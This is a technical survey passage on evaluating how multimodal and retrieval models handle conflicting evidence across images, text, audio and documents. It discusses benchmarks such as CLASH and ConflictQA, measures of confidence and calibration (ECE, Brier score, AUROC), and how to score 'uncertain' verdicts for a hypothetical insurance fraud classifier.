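Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) built the test cases in *CLASH* from photographs in MS COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash change one object or attribute in each caption, for example from "snowboarder" to "skier", and write a question about that detail. The four options were the image's answer, the caption's answer, a plausible answer found in neither, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer". They changed captions because edited photographs often look unnatural.

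The instructions ruled out subjective words such as "beautiful" and pairs such as "open" and "closed". A second model filtered out synonyms, vague terms and questions that did not target the changed word, and a person then accepted or rejected each test case. Of the final 1,289 cases, 655 have a changed object and 634 have a changed attribute.

| Model | Reported the conflict (%) | Gave the image's answer (%) | Gave the caption's answer (%) |
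|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| InstructBLIP-T5-xxl | 63.9 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |

The remaining answers chose the fourth option or had the wrong format. Popordanoska and colleagues describe the ability they test as spontaneous detection, but they told the models in the prompt to choose the conflict option if the image and description contradicted each other. A classifier whose prompt offers only "front" and "rear" has neither that instruction nor a conflict option. The answer format also matters. GPT-4.1 Mini reported 40% of the conflicts when it wrote its own answer instead of choosing an option.

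InstructBLIP does much better than InternVL in the table but much worse on the matched cases, which use the original captions, so image and text agree. On those, InternVL answered 93% of questions correctly and InstructBLIP 43%. Over both kinds of case, InternVL scored 54% and InstructBLIP 53%. These control results cover seven open models, so they don't include false-alarm rates for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

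CLASH tests simple contradictions, and models can score lower on harder ones. In 271 additional cases where the caption got a spatial relation wrong, such as "left" instead of "right", GPT-5 reported 68% of the conflicts.

### The same evidence as text or as an image

Lee and colleagues tested whether the form of the evidence matters when its content stays the same. They gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training, either as ordinary text or as a picture of that text. On ConflictQA, a dataset of such passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the picture in about 53% of cases and the text in about 21%. GPT-4o also followed pictures more often on ConflictQA, but followed text more often on a second dataset, NQ-Swap.

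They then gave the models two passages at once, one as text and one as a picture, with each supporting a different false answer. Every passage appeared in both forms, and every pair in both orders. Since both answers were false, Lee and colleagues measured preference:

*G* = 100 × (*I* − *T*) / (*I* + *T*),

where *I* is the share of cases in which the model gave the picture's answer three times out of three, and *T* is the same share for the text. A value of +100 means that the model's consistent choices always followed the picture, and −100 that they always followed the text.

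| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38 | 79 | −56 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 | −47 | 22 |
| OmniVinci | −65 | 87 | 1 | −1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

Reversing the order of the picture and text changed the preferred modality for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. The second count may be 7, because an appendix gives one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results with the opposite sign. InternVL3-8B almost always followed the text when the picture came first but clearly preferred pictures when the text came first, so a tester who used only one order would miss the reversal.

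An average can also hide changes in individual cases. OmniVinci appears neutral on NQ-Swap in both orders, but changing the order flipped its preference in 34% of cases. Order alone does not explain the large swings on ConflictQA, because the measured gap never exceeded about 20 points when both passages came in the same form.

On ConflictQA, most of the open models favoured whichever source came second. Deng and colleagues found the reverse in Phi-3.5, which favoured text more when the text came before the image. There is therefore no standard correction for order, and a tester has to run both orders.

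NQ-Swap creates a contradiction by replacing the answer in a real passage and leaving almost everything else unchanged, whereas ConflictQA uses separately written passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that preferences grow stronger as the passages diverge. If so, changing one word in the driver's statement could produce a different result from rewriting the whole statement, even if both versions put the damage at the rear.

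### Artificial and natural conflicts

Each artificial conflict has an exact counterpart in which the modalities agree, but artificial conflicts may not resemble those a classifier meets in use. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a caption about a horse beside a picture of a car is rather artificial. Such crude contradictions can make a model look safer than it is. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models on text that contradicted their own knowledge. Psychology questions misled the models most often, and the models also flagged those conflicts least often, which the paper attributes to the conflicts being highly plausible. A statement that names the wrong bumper is therefore a better test than one that says the car sank in a lake.

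Natural conflicts are more realistic than artificial ones but rarely have a matching case without the conflict. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested both kinds on agents, which are language models that search and use tools over several steps. In the artificial tests, the questions were the same with and without conflict, and an agent running GPT-5 scored 3% when its two passages contradicted each other and 58% when they agreed. In the natural tests, the questions differed, and the results were erratic. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, an agent running Qwen3.5-9B scored 64% with conflict and 32% without. Conflict is unlikely to have doubled the agent's accuracy, and Sun and colleagues warn that such differences may reflect the choice of questions.

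Statistical adjustment can partly replace exact matching. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) scored the mismatch between words and voice from 0 to 1 in three collections of speech, which were acted, conversational and spontaneous. After they adjusted for the emotion expressed, greater mismatch went with more errors in all three collections when the model heard the audio. With transcripts alone, the direction of this relationship in one collection depended on whether the audio model or a separate text model read them. The single-modality runs should therefore use the same model as the combined run.

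*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) directly compares natural and artificial conflicts in business documents. Five models recognised both kinds about equally well, with a difference of 4 points. But the comparison included only 27 natural conflicts, and the margin for treating the two kinds as equivalent was 20 points, so a substantial difference could remain.

A compromise is to insert contradictions into real material, as Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) did with online product listings in *CrossCheck-Bench*. Human experts averaged 95% on the resulting questions, so the questions were answerable, but the best model averaged 77%. Before adding contradictions, Tian and colleagues used GPT-4o to find discrepancies already in the listings and corrected them. A tester working with real claims could instead keep such discrepancies as a small set of natural conflicts.

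### Unreadable evidence and leaking labels

A case may pass the single-modality runs and still become unreadable in the final test if the software prepares its images differently. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL images processed as LLaVA processes them, its preference between a picture and the same passage as text moved from +10 to −37. The single-modality runs should therefore use the same image size and processing as the combined prompts. Deliberately blurring an image is a separate test of how a model's preference changes with the quality of the evidence.

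Labels can leak when the same modality is misleading in every conflict. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 video clips in which the words suggest the wrong sentiment, for instance because the speaker is sarcastic. They kept a clip only if most of a panel of text-only models misclassified the sentiment of its transcript, and human annotators then confirmed the conflict. The best untrained multimodal model got 33% right, while reversing a text-only model's answers got 94% right without any sound or video.

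Wang and colleagues therefore added 280 clips in which the words are right and a facial expression or gesture misleads. Reversing the text-only answers solved under 1% of these. This method would still score 65% over all 900 clips because the first group is larger, but weighting the two groups equally lowers the score to 48%. They also compared answers from the muted video with answers from the same video and its transcript. Adding the transcript lowered the accuracy of three models by 46 to 53 points, so the models could interpret much of the visual evidence but failed to use it when they also had the transcript.

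The labelling method can cause a related fault. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) takes the majority of three labels, one each for the sound, the picture and the whole clip. If the sound and the picture separately suggest the same wrong emotion, those two labels override the label for the whole clip, which removes the cases where meaning depends on the combination. Annotators can also carry an impression from one modality to the next. For *EmoMM* (2026), they saw only one modality at a time and labelled text first, then audio, then video.

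In the insurance test, the photograph is right in every conflict, so a model could score well by ignoring all statements. The tester should add claims in which the statement is right and the photograph shows another car, and both kinds of conflict should include front and rear damage. The prompt must then contain some clue to which source is right, such as a number plate that does not match the claim, because without one no classifier could do better than chance on the conflicting prompts.

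## Measuring confidence on the conflicting cases

The classifier labels each of the ten prompts built from one insurance claim "front" or "rear". To test whether it is overconfident on the conflicting prompts, a tester also needs a confidence for each label and a score that summarises the confidences over many claims. A poor choice of either can hide overconfidence.

### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

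A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score *z*, and software converts these scores into probabilities. When the answer is one of a few fixed labels, the tester can compare the scores of those labels alone:

P(front) = exp(*z*(front)) / [exp(*z*(front)) + exp(*z*(rear))].

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) uses label-only confidence for yes/no questions, which is the chosen label's probability divided by the total probability of the labels. The alternative is the label's probability over the whole vocabulary. If a model gives 0.60 to "front", 0.20 to "rear" and 0.20 to all other tokens together, the label-only confidence is 0.75 and the whole-vocabulary confidence is 0.60. Al Nazi and colleagues had to use one form for some models and the other for the rest, and they warn against comparing the two.

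Token probability can show from a single response that competing labels were close, but some model services do not supply it. It is also uninformative when a model puts nearly all the probability on one answer every time. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the token probability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 0.999 over 2,000 questions about images and never fell below 0.9, yet only 55.6% of the answers were right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that if a model reasons in writing before it answers, the token probability mostly measures how well the answer fits that reasoning.

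Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, only a model that gives a number when instructed to. The result can depend heavily on when the model is asked. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, asked models to call each answer certain or uncertain. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a wrong answer certain on 14% of questions when it gave the answer and the confidence together, and on 67% when it judged its answer in a second turn. The difference was 11 percentage points on a second dataset and about zero on a third.

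For agreement, the tester puts the same prompt to the model *K* times with random sampling and takes the share of answers that match the most common one:

agreement = (answers equal to the most common answer) / *K*.

With two labels, agreement ranges from 0.5 to 1. It works with any model but takes *K* times as much compute, and it detects only instability, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. Ding and colleagues found this tendency in Qwen2.5-VL. They used a threshold to convert agreement to certain or uncertain, and the result matched the correctness of the model's answers on only 54% of questions in one dataset. When they replaced some of the samples with answers from two other models, the figure rose to 82%.

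When evidence conflicts, the samples used to measure confidence should cover both orders of the documents, because the model's answer can depend on which comes first. Han and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether exercise can lower cholesterol and supplied two documents that disagreed. The model answered "yes" when the correct document came first and "no" when the other did, each time with a probability that rounds to 1.000. Ten samples from either prompt would almost certainly agree with one another, but five samples from each would split evenly.

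All of these measures can stay high when a modality becomes unreadable. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 photographs of food with four possible names each, both undamaged and with six kinds of damage at three strengths. Severe darkening lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.22, about chance, but mean stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and mean token probability by only 0.06. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) also describes wrong answers on which both are close to 100%.

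### Stated confidence and the reasoning before it

If a model writes that the driver's statement contradicts the photograph and then gives a confidence of 0.9, a reader will assume that the 0.9 takes the contradiction into account. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that assumption. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the same model with extra training in stating its confidence, on math problems with images.

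In one test, they divided a response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. They then replaced only one part with a different version and recorded how the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the share of comparisons with a divergence of at most 0.1, which they count as little change.

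| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The confidence often stayed the same even when the answer changed. The reasoning had more influence, particularly in Qwen3-VL-4B, so it is fair to say that the description and the answer had little influence, but saying the same of the reasoning would understate its effect. The divergence also does not indicate whether confidence rose or fell, so a large value does not show that better reasoning received higher confidence.

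In a second test, Yang and colleagues hid growing portions of the response from the model before it stated its confidence. Its confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the response, then rose when they hid all of it. They also found places where the model had written something like "wait" or "let me recheck", and measured its confidence in the final answer just before the remark and just after the sentence that followed. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the two values differed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither model's confidence fell systematically. The recheck test provides weaker evidence than the others because a recheck can succeed, which gives the model good reason to be as confident as before.

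A tester who can edit a model's response can run the same kind of check on a conflict set. If the response mentions a contradiction, the tester replaces that remark with a statement that the sources agree, then asks for the confidence again. If the confidence stays the same, the remark did not affect it.

### Formulas for scoring confidence

For *n* cases, let *cᵢ* be the confidence in the verdict on case *i*, and let *aᵢ* be 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is

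gap = (1/*n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *aᵢ*).

Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap, many studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the tester sorts the cases into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares mean confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |mean confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of cases in the bin. Errors in different bins no longer cancel, but the result does not show whether the classifier is too confident or not confident enough.

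The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *aᵢ*)².

This score needs no bins, and a classifier gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The score rises when confidence is badly calibrated, but also when the cases are hard.

None of these formulas directly measures whether confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. That is the purpose of the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

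AUROC = P(*c* of a random right verdict > *c* of a random wrong verdict) + ½ P(the two are equal).

An AUROC of 1 means that every right verdict has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a classifier can inflate them all without changing its AUROC.

A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated but still rank correct answers poorly against errors. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), one vision-language model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. On the same predictions, the model's token probability had a worse ECE, at 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. The stated confidence was nearly always about 0.9, which matched the model's accuracy of about 90% but did little to separate correct answers from errors.

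A practical use of confidence is to accept only the verdicts above some threshold *t* and send the rest to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(*t*) = share of all cases with *c* ≥ *t*,

risk(*t*) = share of those cases in which the verdict is wrong.

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it summarises the curve. As with the AUROC, the confidences affect this area only through their order, but the area also falls when the classifier becomes more accurate. If one classifier has a smaller area than another, the area alone therefore doesn't show whether it ranks its answers better, gets more of them right, or both.

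Rare but extremely confident errors can disappear in all of these scores. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that gives each case

*c* if the verdict is right, and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong.

The score is an average over users who each accept a verdict only above their own confidence threshold and lose more from an error the higher that threshold is. A model that declines every case scores 0. A wrong verdict scores −1.40 at a confidence of 0.90 and −3.62 at 0.99, while its Brier penalty grows only from 0.81 to 0.98. A wrong verdict at a confidence of 1 scores minus infinity, so testers have to cap confidences below 1. They also have to report the cap, because a few capped errors can dominate the average.

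### A thousand cases, two hundred of them in conflict

Suppose a test set contains 800 agreeing cases and 200 conflicting ones. The classifier gives every agreeing case a confidence of 0.93 and is right on 92% of them. It gives every conflicting case 0.90 and is right on 55%.

| Measure | 800 agreeing | 200 conflicting | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.846 |
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.924 |
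| Overconfidence gap | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.078 |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.078 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.370 | 0.133 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Wu and colleagues' score | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.55 |

An overall gap of 0.078 can average a negligible gap on the cases without conflicts and a very large one on the cases with them: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.35. The average makes the overconfidence look mild, and it depends on how many conflicts the tester included. It would be 0.027 with conflicts in 5% of cases and 0.18 with conflicts in half of them. To predict the overall gap in use, a tester should weight each of the two gaps by the share of such cases expected there.

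The AUROC is misleading in a different way. Confidence can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones within a group, because every case in the group has the same confidence. The overall value of 0.73, which looks fairly good, comes entirely from the slightly lower confidence on conflicting cases, where there are more errors. A threshold of 0.92 would cut the error rate from 15.4% to 8%, but only by declining all 200 conflicting cases. That doesn't help someone who needs verdicts on those cases, because selecting by confidence leaves their error rate at 45%. The negative score in the last row means that, averaged over Wu and colleagues' range of users, declining all the conflicting cases would be better than relying on the stated confidence of 0.90.

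The same masking can occur in real data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' confidence at successive points in tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks.

### How many cases, and how many bins

The gap is an average, so its standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of *c* − *a*. On the conflict set above, *s* is 0.50 and the standard error is 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.42. With 20 conflicting cases, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.57. An interval of 0.05 on either side requires about 380 cases.

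The cases must be separate. Ten prompts built from one insurance claim share a photograph and will tend to succeed or fail together, so counting them as ten cases makes the interval too narrow. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which the tester draws whole claims at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the gap. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If each claim has both an agreeing and a conflicting version, the tester can measure the effect of the conflict directly by computing the difference between the two gaps in every sample.

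ECE needs more cases than the gap does, because chance differences in one bin never cancel those in another. A perfectly calibrated two-label classifier with 200 cases spread evenly over the five bins between 0.5 and 1 will have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, although the true value is zero. With 2,000 cases, it will be about 0.016. A small conflict set therefore tends to have a higher ECE than a large agreeing set even if the model is perfectly calibrated on both, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of cases from each.

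The bin edges also matter, since stated confidences tend to be round numbers that fall exactly on them. Suppose accuracy on the 800 agreeing cases were 0.96 instead of 0.92, making the classifier slightly underconfident there. The ECE over all 1,000 cases is then 0.046 if 0.90 and 0.93 share a bin, but 0.094 if 0.90 falls in the bin below. It is safer to give each distinct stated confidence its own bin, provided each has enough cases.

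The precision of an AUROC is limited by the size of the smaller group, which for an accurate classifier is the wrong verdicts. Ferdous reports an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 undamaged photographs, so the model made one mistake. The AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability. The intervals do not overlap, but they reflect only variation among the 99 right answers, not how the model would rank a second mistake. The result for moderately darkened photographs is better evidence because it includes eight mistakes. Stated confidence scored 0.61 on these, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.79, and token probability scored 0.92, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.99.

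### When the text contradicts the audio

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, measured confidence on artificial conflicts. They took 3,000 samples from three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, naming vocal sounds such as coughs, and recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. They paired each recording with a faithful, contradictory or irrelevant description, much as Deng and colleagues did with images. The prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate or irrelevant.

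They tested seven models for accuracy and two of these for confidence, using the highest token probability. The two models achieved the following accuracy.

| Task and model | Audio alone (%) | Faithful text (%) | Contradictory text (%) | Irrelevant text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio | 87.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 75.5 |
| Everyday sounds, SeaLLMs-Audio | 72.8 | 99.9 | 1.3 | 81.8 |
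| Vocal sounds, Qwen2-Audio | 85.4 | 99.8 | 11.8 | 85.7 |
| Vocal sounds, SeaLLMs-Audio | 65.2 | 98.4 | 7.1 | 49.7 |
| Emotion, Qwen2-Audio | 41.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Emotion, SeaLLMs-Audio | 49.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 47.2 |

Token probability was at least as high with contradictory text as with faithful text. It fell slightly only with irrelevant text, which did far less damage than contradictory text. Wang and colleagues chart the confidences without giving exact values, but when accuracy is close to 1%, the overconfidence gap nearly equals the mean confidence. In these models, token probability apparently measured how clearly the description answered the question, whether or not the recording supported it.

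The results on everyday and vocal sounds are the most convincing, because Qwen2-Audio could answer over 85% of those questions from the audio alone. It answered only 42% of the emotion questions that way, so in many of those cases it had little evidence from the audio to weigh against the text. The text also contradicted the audio more directly than a real transcript or caption usually would. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the questions and answers, so a contradictory one typically stated a wrong answer outright.

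Qwen2-Audio's internal activity contained some information about the conflict. A simple classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on this activity distinguished faithful from contradictory prompts with up to 98% accuracy, though differences in wording between the two kinds of description might account for part of this. Telling the model to prioritise the audio barely changed the model's accuracy. Further training on 1,000 mismatched samples raised its accuracy on everyday sounds from 1.5% to 42.1% when the text was contradictory, but lowered it from 100% to 90.9% when the text was faithful.

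Al Nazi and colleagues' tests with video, audio and text show a milder version of the same pattern across more models. Eight of their models supplied token probabilities. On the synthetic half of the benchmark, without step-by-step reasoning, these models' overconfidence gaps were 2 to 10 points when all three modalities matched, 6 to 17 points with one modality replaced, and 15 to 35 points with two replaced. The widening described earlier for Gemini 2.5 appeared at both steps in all eight models.

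### Contradictory medical documents, without a second modality

Han and colleagues tested whether overconfidence on conflicting cases also occurs when the conflict is between two texts, which would show that it is not specific to multimodal prompts. They used 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, answered every question under five conditions. The table gives averages over the models, with confidence computed from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

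| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Correct first, then incorrect | 0.825 | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Incorrect first, then correct | 0.714 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

Adding the incorrect document after the correct one lowered accuracy by 9 points and confidence by 5, which widened the gap between them by about 4 points. Placing the incorrect document first lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 6, widening the gap by about 14. Confidence fell by nearly the same amount in both orders, although accuracy fell more than twice as far when the incorrect document came first.

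A comparison with the third row shows that confidence depended little on whether the documents conflicted. When Han and colleagues added the correct document to a prompt that contained only the incorrect one, accuracy rose by 29 or 40 points, depending on the order of the documents, while mean confidence changed by less than one point.

Reversing the order of the documents changed the model's answer on 19% of questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.5-9B to 25% for Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the most confident verdicts gave limited protection against errors. The most confident quarter was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the full set when the incorrect document came first, but 2 points less accurate when the incorrect document was the only one provided.

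Han and colleagues improved on this by combining confidence with a detector trained to recognise confident errors. In the incorrect-first condition, the combination raised the selected quarter's accuracy by another 14 points. However, they trained a separate detector for each condition, using labelled answers from that condition, so someone who does not know which documents are misleading cannot choose the right detector. A version trained without those labels, on how far confidence dropped from its level with the correct document alone, ranked errors worse than plain confidence did.

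Two models did not follow the average pattern. Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.021 with the correct document first and 0.035 with the incorrect one first, compared with 0.059 with no documents. In the same two orders, Meditron3-8B, a model adapted to medicine, had ECEs of 0.048 and 0.022, compared with 0.164 with no documents. In the other four models, ECE was higher with the incorrect document first than with no documents. Conflicting evidence therefore does not always lead to overconfidence, even in fairly small models.

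The effect on accuracy was far smaller than in the audio study, where contradictory text left almost no correct answers. This difference does not prove that conflict between modalities is worse than conflict within one, because the models, questions and bluntness of the contradictions also differed. A proper comparison would present the same two pieces of evidence once as two texts and once as a text and a recording.

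### Where an extra modality goes with better calibration

Three studies suggest that adding a modality, or reasoning with it, can improve confidence estimates. None includes a conflict between modalities, so they test whether an image inflates confidence in general, and it appears that it doesn't necessarily do so.

Ding and colleagues compared three vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from, using matching pairs of questions. For example, they asked the text-only model how many humans have landed on Mars, then showed the vision-language model a picture of Mars and asked how many have landed on "this planet". Each model labelled its own answer certain or uncertain.

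| Model | Input | Accuracy (%) | Certain (%) | Certain but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | text | 14.1 | 98.9 | 84.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | image and text | 8.8 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | text | 22.5 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | image and text | 14.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | text | 28.5 | 21.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | image and text | 18.5 | 21.8 | 13.5 |

In the LLaVA and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language model was much less overconfident than the text-only model. Ding and colleagues suggest that vision-language models are aware of their limited ability to combine modalities. They measure this awareness by how often a model is either certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and all three vision-language models scored higher than their text-only counterparts.

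A simpler explanation is that the vision-language models labeled more answers uncertain on a task where nearly all answers were wrong. A classifier that labeled every answer uncertain would have judged its own correctness accurately on 82–91% of the image questions, compared with 53–76% for the three models. In the Qwen pair, both models were certain equally often, but the model with the image gave more wrong answers that it had labeled certain.

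*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,500 questions about photographs, using three kinds of input. With the photograph, accuracy was 88.3% and the ECE of the token probability was 0.088. With a written description in place of the photograph, accuracy fell to 72.3% and ECE rose to 0.254. With a picture generated from that description, accuracy was 84.4% and ECE was 0.149.

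Kim and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image itself helps calibration, because the generated picture contained no information about the photograph beyond what was in the description. But if the calibration error was all overconfidence, mean confidence was between 97% and 99% whether the evidence was a photograph, a generated picture or a written description. In that case, the image improved calibration mainly by making more answers right.

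On general-knowledge questions without an image, LLaVA had an ECE of 0.420, while Vicuna, the text model inside it, had 0.201. A vision-language model's confidence from text alone may therefore be inflated because the image is missing, which would distort any sum of log-odds from separate single-modality runs.

The strongest evidence on this side comes from models that use images in their reasoning. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the ECE of stated confidence in ten vision-language models. Two of them, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can work with an image as they reason instead of only describing it in words. The table compares these two with three others on MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with images, and on IsoBench, which presents the same problem either as an image or as text.

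| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMMU-Pro ECE | IsoBench ECE, image | IsoBench ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

On MMMU-Pro, o1, which reasons in text, had five times the calibration error of o3. Their accuracy differed by 3 points, too little to explain the gap. Xuan and colleagues attribute it to o3's visual reasoning. But o3 and o4-mini are also newer than o1 and come from the same company, so other changes in training could be responsible. o4-mini can also reason visually, yet it was much less well calibrated than o3.

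The IsoBench columns show the opposite for most models. Four of the five models in the table were worse calibrated when the same content came as an image instead of text, and only o3 was better. If a classifier receives both, its confidence in the image and its confidence in the text may therefore be wrong by different amounts even before the two conflict.

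## Judging the verdict "uncertain"

In fraud and bot detection, "uncertain" is never the true label. A tester who wants to score an output such as "uncertain, confidence 0.95" therefore has to decide first what the 0.95 refers to.

### What the 0.95 may refer to

A verdict of "uncertain" with 95% confidence can mean that strong evidence on both sides favors neither label, or that the prompt contains too little evidence to decide. These readings can imply different probabilities of fraud. If the evidence is balanced after accounting for how common fraud is, the probability is near 0.5. With no evidence, it stays at the base rate. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, a claim with an empty file has a 0.95 probability of being genuine, so the model could have given a definite verdict.

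The number may also be meaningless, supplied only because the prompt required one. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions and then tested it with a rigid answer format. After one training run, the model chose "answer" on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency prices and weather, and each time entered "NA" as its probability. Other versions gave numbers, but their training examples contained only two probabilities, 10 and 90. In the rigid format, these versions averaged 84% confidence on answerable questions and got 57% right.

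### Conflict and lack of evidence

*EvidentialRAG* (2026), which describes a method for answering questions from several retrieved documents, separates conflict from ignorance by counting evidence for each answer. It borrows a formula from subjective logic, a theory of opinions held with varying certainty. In the usual form for two labels, with *e* for the amount of evidence,

*S* = *e*(fraud) + *e*(genuine) + 2,

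belief in a label = *e*(label) / *S*, and ignorance = 2 / *S*.

With 18 units of evidence on each side, belief in each label is 0.47 and ignorance is 0.05. With no evidence, both beliefs are 0 and ignorance is 1. Dividing the ignorance equally gives a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but the cases can be distinguished by their ignorance. An irrelevant document adds nothing to either side, and the method deliberately does not count it as evidence for "unknown". A classifier that returns "uncertain" at 0.95 may be counting irrelevant documents that way.

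People who label test cases also need rules for telling conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), five annotators compared claims written by a language model with news articles. Annotators who found both supporting and refuting evidence first tried to reconcile it. For example, if one article named China as the most populous country and a later one named India, the dates might explain the difference. If the annotators couldn't reconcile the evidence, they labeled the claim "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution". They used "insufficient evidence" for claims that the articles neither supported nor contradicted.

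Annotators recorded their doubts in a separate column. An annotator who was unsure whether a single piece of evidence was strong enough had to pick the more likely label and tick "uncertain", rather than choose "conflicting". Agreement was 0.68 on claims where nobody ticked "uncertain" and 0.38 on the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The rule that barred annotators from settling a conflict by trusting the more credible article does not suit a fraud classifier, which should use any available information about the reliability of its sources. The VeriTrail system also has only three verdicts. It labels a claim "inconclusive" when a conflict is unresolved and "not fully supported" when evidence is missing. That works because the verdict is about whether the sources support the claim, and sources that don't mention a claim don't support it. A fraud classifier must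 judge whether fraud occurred, and an insurance file that doesn't mention fraud is much weaker evidence for answering no.

### Three ways to score the same 30 cases

Suppose a test contains 100 insurance claims, half of them fraudulent. A classifier gives definite verdicts on 70 and gets 63 right. It returns "uncertain, 0.95" on the other 30, and investigators later find that 24 of those were fraudulent.

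Metropolitansky and Larson left inconclusive verdicts out of their main scores, then counted them first as all right and then as all wrong. The results changed little, because these verdicts covered only 4% of claims in one dataset and 8% in the other. Here the same check gives an accuracy from 63% to 93%, so the tester needs a better rule for scoring "uncertain".

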